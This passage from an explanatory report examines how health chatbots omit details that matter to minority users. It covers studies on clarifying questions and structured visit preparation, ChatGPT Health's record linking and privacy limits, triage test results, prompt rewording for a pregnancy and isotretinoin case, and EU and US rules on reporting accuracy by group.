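On average, the reviewers had examined and rejected 11.4% of the retrieved studies, and the remaining 26.7% were in neither group. Researchers got more studies, but the mix was similar whether the user claimed to be a patient, a clinician or a researcher, which is mildly reassuring about skew between users. The percentages do not show how many of the experts' studies the chatbots missed, which matters more for judging omissions.

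Even a perfect search can't fill gaps in research, so it will find few trials in pregnant women if few exist. The wording of a question can also lead the search to poorer documents. For drug questions, a chatbot could reduce this risk by always checking the official label and a current guideline. It would then find the genetic test for carbamazepine. These checks would make answers slower, and the model would still have to judge which of the many warnings on a label to mention.

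### Asking before answering

Doctors ask questions because patients don't know which details matter. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by other researchers in which models did well on written medical cases. When members of the public acted out the cases and consulted the same models, performance at identifying the conditions fell by more than half.

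In the main study by Sayres and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash asked no question in 90% of its first replies. The researchers built a version that asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, and 130 American adults tried both on their own health concerns without knowing which was which. They preferred the questioning version for helpfulness and for fitting their situation, but had no clear preference on efficiency or on which one they would use again.

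This remedy failed in an earlier round, when the chatbot placed its questions in or after long answers. Only one of ten participants answered them directly, and one thought they were "just questions for me to ask myself". The final version put the questions in one column and the best answer so far in another. The ordinary chatbot had no such layout, so the layout may explain some of the final version's success. The study did not measure whether the answers were more accurate, and the researchers cite other work in which telling models to ask clarifying questions made them perform worse.

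A larger Google study measured gains from a structured chatbot. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American adults preparing for a doctor's appointment to an ordinary chatbot or a structured one, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The structured version asked about symptoms, history and the reason for the visit, then explained what to expect and suggested questions for the doctor. The analysis covered 802 people.

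| Result | Ordinary chatbot | Structured chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors judged the preparation comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Doctors judged that it fitted the patient's situation | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Patient felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |

The doctors, who did not know which version they were rating, found both about equally safe. The gains can't all be due to the questions, since the structured version had several other instructions. The doctors also reviewed only completed conversations. Users abandoned about 42% of conversations with either version, and a long series of questions will not help someone who gives up halfway.

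The study's biggest weakness as evidence on majority skew is that it excluded people who were pregnant or had a known mental health disorder or sexually transmitted infection. Pregnant women are among the users a chatbot most needs to question, because many will not think to mention their pregnancy when they ask about a headache. The study also did not test whether the questions helped the model spot a rare disease. Patients' ratings were not significantly correlated with doctors' ratings, so a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that the chatbot asked the right questions.

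### The case for connecting medical records

Health records can supply details that users forget to mention. ChatGPT Health, a record-linking feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, can use test results, medicines and past visits. OpenAI found that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the separate health area, so it now lets ChatGPT use the records in any conversation. A user with a food allergy can ask for a recipe without mentioning the allergy and get one that takes account of it.

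A record can therefore reduce majority skew even when the user doesn't know which detail matters. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission before it uses the records. OpenAI says it does not use them to train its main models or target advertising. It also says it asked hundreds of physicians to help write its tests and had physicians try the feature before release. But its July announcement gives no figure for how much connecting records improves the answers.

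Records can also be out of date, and OpenAI warns that one may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking. People who rarely see a doctor have little in their records, so the feature is least useful to some of those who have nobody else to ask.

The most obvious drawback is the risk to privacy. The American health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them, but Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026) points out that it does not cover consumer health apps. Users therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's promises. If they disconnect a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything quoted in a conversation stays until they delete the conversation.

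Barnhart (2026), in *Solidarity or Segregation?*, argues more broadly against the product. If a patient who can't afford her medicine asks about delaying a dose, the chatbot could accurately reply that one late dose carries little risk, and she might then start rationing the drug. Barnhart also fears that cheap chatbots will give governments an excuse not to fund clinics, leaving some people with a doctor and others with only a chatbot. These are predictions, not observed effects. For someone with no doctor to call at night, the alternative to the chatbot may also be no advice at all.

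### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of emergencies?

Critics of ChatGPT Health often cite a test in *Nature Medicine*. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that in this test, the product recommended too little urgency for 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much for 64.8% of cases that patients could manage at home. In the emergencies it got wrong, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once.

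Both errors lean towards the middle of the scale. In the published reviews of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) suggest that very urgent and very mild cases may be scarce in the training data. That would make the errors a form of majority skew, but the researchers had no access to the data. They found no significant effect of the patient's race or gender.

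The 51.6% figure is a weak estimate of how often the product misses emergencies. It comes from 16 versions each of four case descriptions, which cover only severe asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers later added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and one reviewer concluded that the product did quite well on them.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the four original descriptions to six other models. The models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time when they had to answer with a letter in the original format, and 50% of the time when they answered in their own words. In every failure of the second kind, the model still told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring scale counted as too slow. The format of a test can therefore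 change the result as much as a remedy might. The study did not test ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't show that the product recommends enough urgency.

In an early version of the *Nature Medicine* test, adding laboratory results to a case about suicidal thoughts stopped ChatGPT Health from showing its message about crisis help. When the researchers tested more cases, they found no simple rule for when the message appeared. A chatbot can evidently miss the most important fact in a conversation even when it has the kind of extra information that medical records provide.

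### Rewriting a vague question

Users can reduce some omissions themselves. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) tested a question from a fictional 23-year-old woman who thinks she may be pregnant and asks what to do. She describes herself as healthy and says "I just take acne capsules". Many acne treatments are harmless in pregnancy, but isotretinoin capsules can cause severe birth defects.

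The researchers had two models generate follow-up questions before answering the woman. GPT-4o generated a question about the name of the medicine. OpenBioLLM-70B, a specialised medical model, generated questions about missed periods and contraception but not about the capsules. The woman then added the word "isotretinoin" to her question.

A fuller version could also ask for exceptions:

> I'm 23 and might be pregnant, but I haven't done a test. I take isotretinoin capsules for acne and no other medicines. What should I do today? Would the usual advice be dangerous for some people, and how would I know if I'm one of them?

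The last question can prompt the chatbot to mention a risk that affects few people. It may also produce a list of unlikely dangers, so the user may need to ask which are serious and what to do about them.

A better question does not guarantee a good answer. After the woman named the drug, GPT-4o's reply included advice to stop taking it if a test was positive and, elsewhere, advice to stop immediately, which is what pharmacists thought she should do. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to look for contradictions in its reply, it missed this one. The study covered one scenario and models from 2024 and early 2025, but it still helps to copy a medicine's name from the packet and to check urgent advice with a pharmacist or doctor.

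Someone who does not know which details matter can start by asking the chatbot what information to provide. This worked with one of the two models here. It takes a minute and requires no assumption about who the user is.

### Reporting results by group and prevalence

Developers who train a model for its average score have more reason to improve its answers on common topics than on rare ones. Suppose a test has 950 questions about common illnesses and 50 about rare ones, and a model correctly answers 90% of the common questions and 20% of the rare ones. Its overall score is 86.5%. Doubling its accuracy on rare illnesses would raise the score to 87.5%, while improving from 90% to 92% on common ones would raise it to 88.4%.

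Publishing separate scores for rare diseases, and for patients of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups, would expose the gap but require bigger tests. With 50 questions, a score of 20% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction, and reducing this to five points takes about 250 questions. Each further division, such as rare diseases in pregnant women, needs its own set. Experts have to write and check these questions, and for some groups the correct answer is uncertain because nobody has done the research.

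OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes tests in which physicians' marking schemes reward completeness and attention to context, which should discourage omissions. However, the overall score on such a test could rise without answers improving for every group. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, cite a review in which 22 of 24 studies found demographic bias in medical models. They propose regular fairness audits, reports of harm and independent safety tests.

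No European Union or US federal law in force in late 2026 appears to require developers of general chatbots to publish their accuracy by ethnic group or by how common a disease is. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Article 10 sets standards for representative data in high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. The Act's original timetable applied these duties to such medical devices only from August 2027.

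The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document how they built a model, including any methods for detecting bias in the data, and publish a summary of the training content. They do not have to publish separate accuracy figures for different groups of users.

In the United States, a 2024 federal rule required health providers and insurers that receive federal money to look for discrimination in the tools they use to make decisions about patients. It does not cover a chatbot that someone consults at home. Medical device law can apply to software intended for diagnosis or treatment, but Liu and Liu note that the threshold varies between countries. The purpose a company states for its chatbot can therefore affect which tests the law requires, even when people use it to diagnose themselves.
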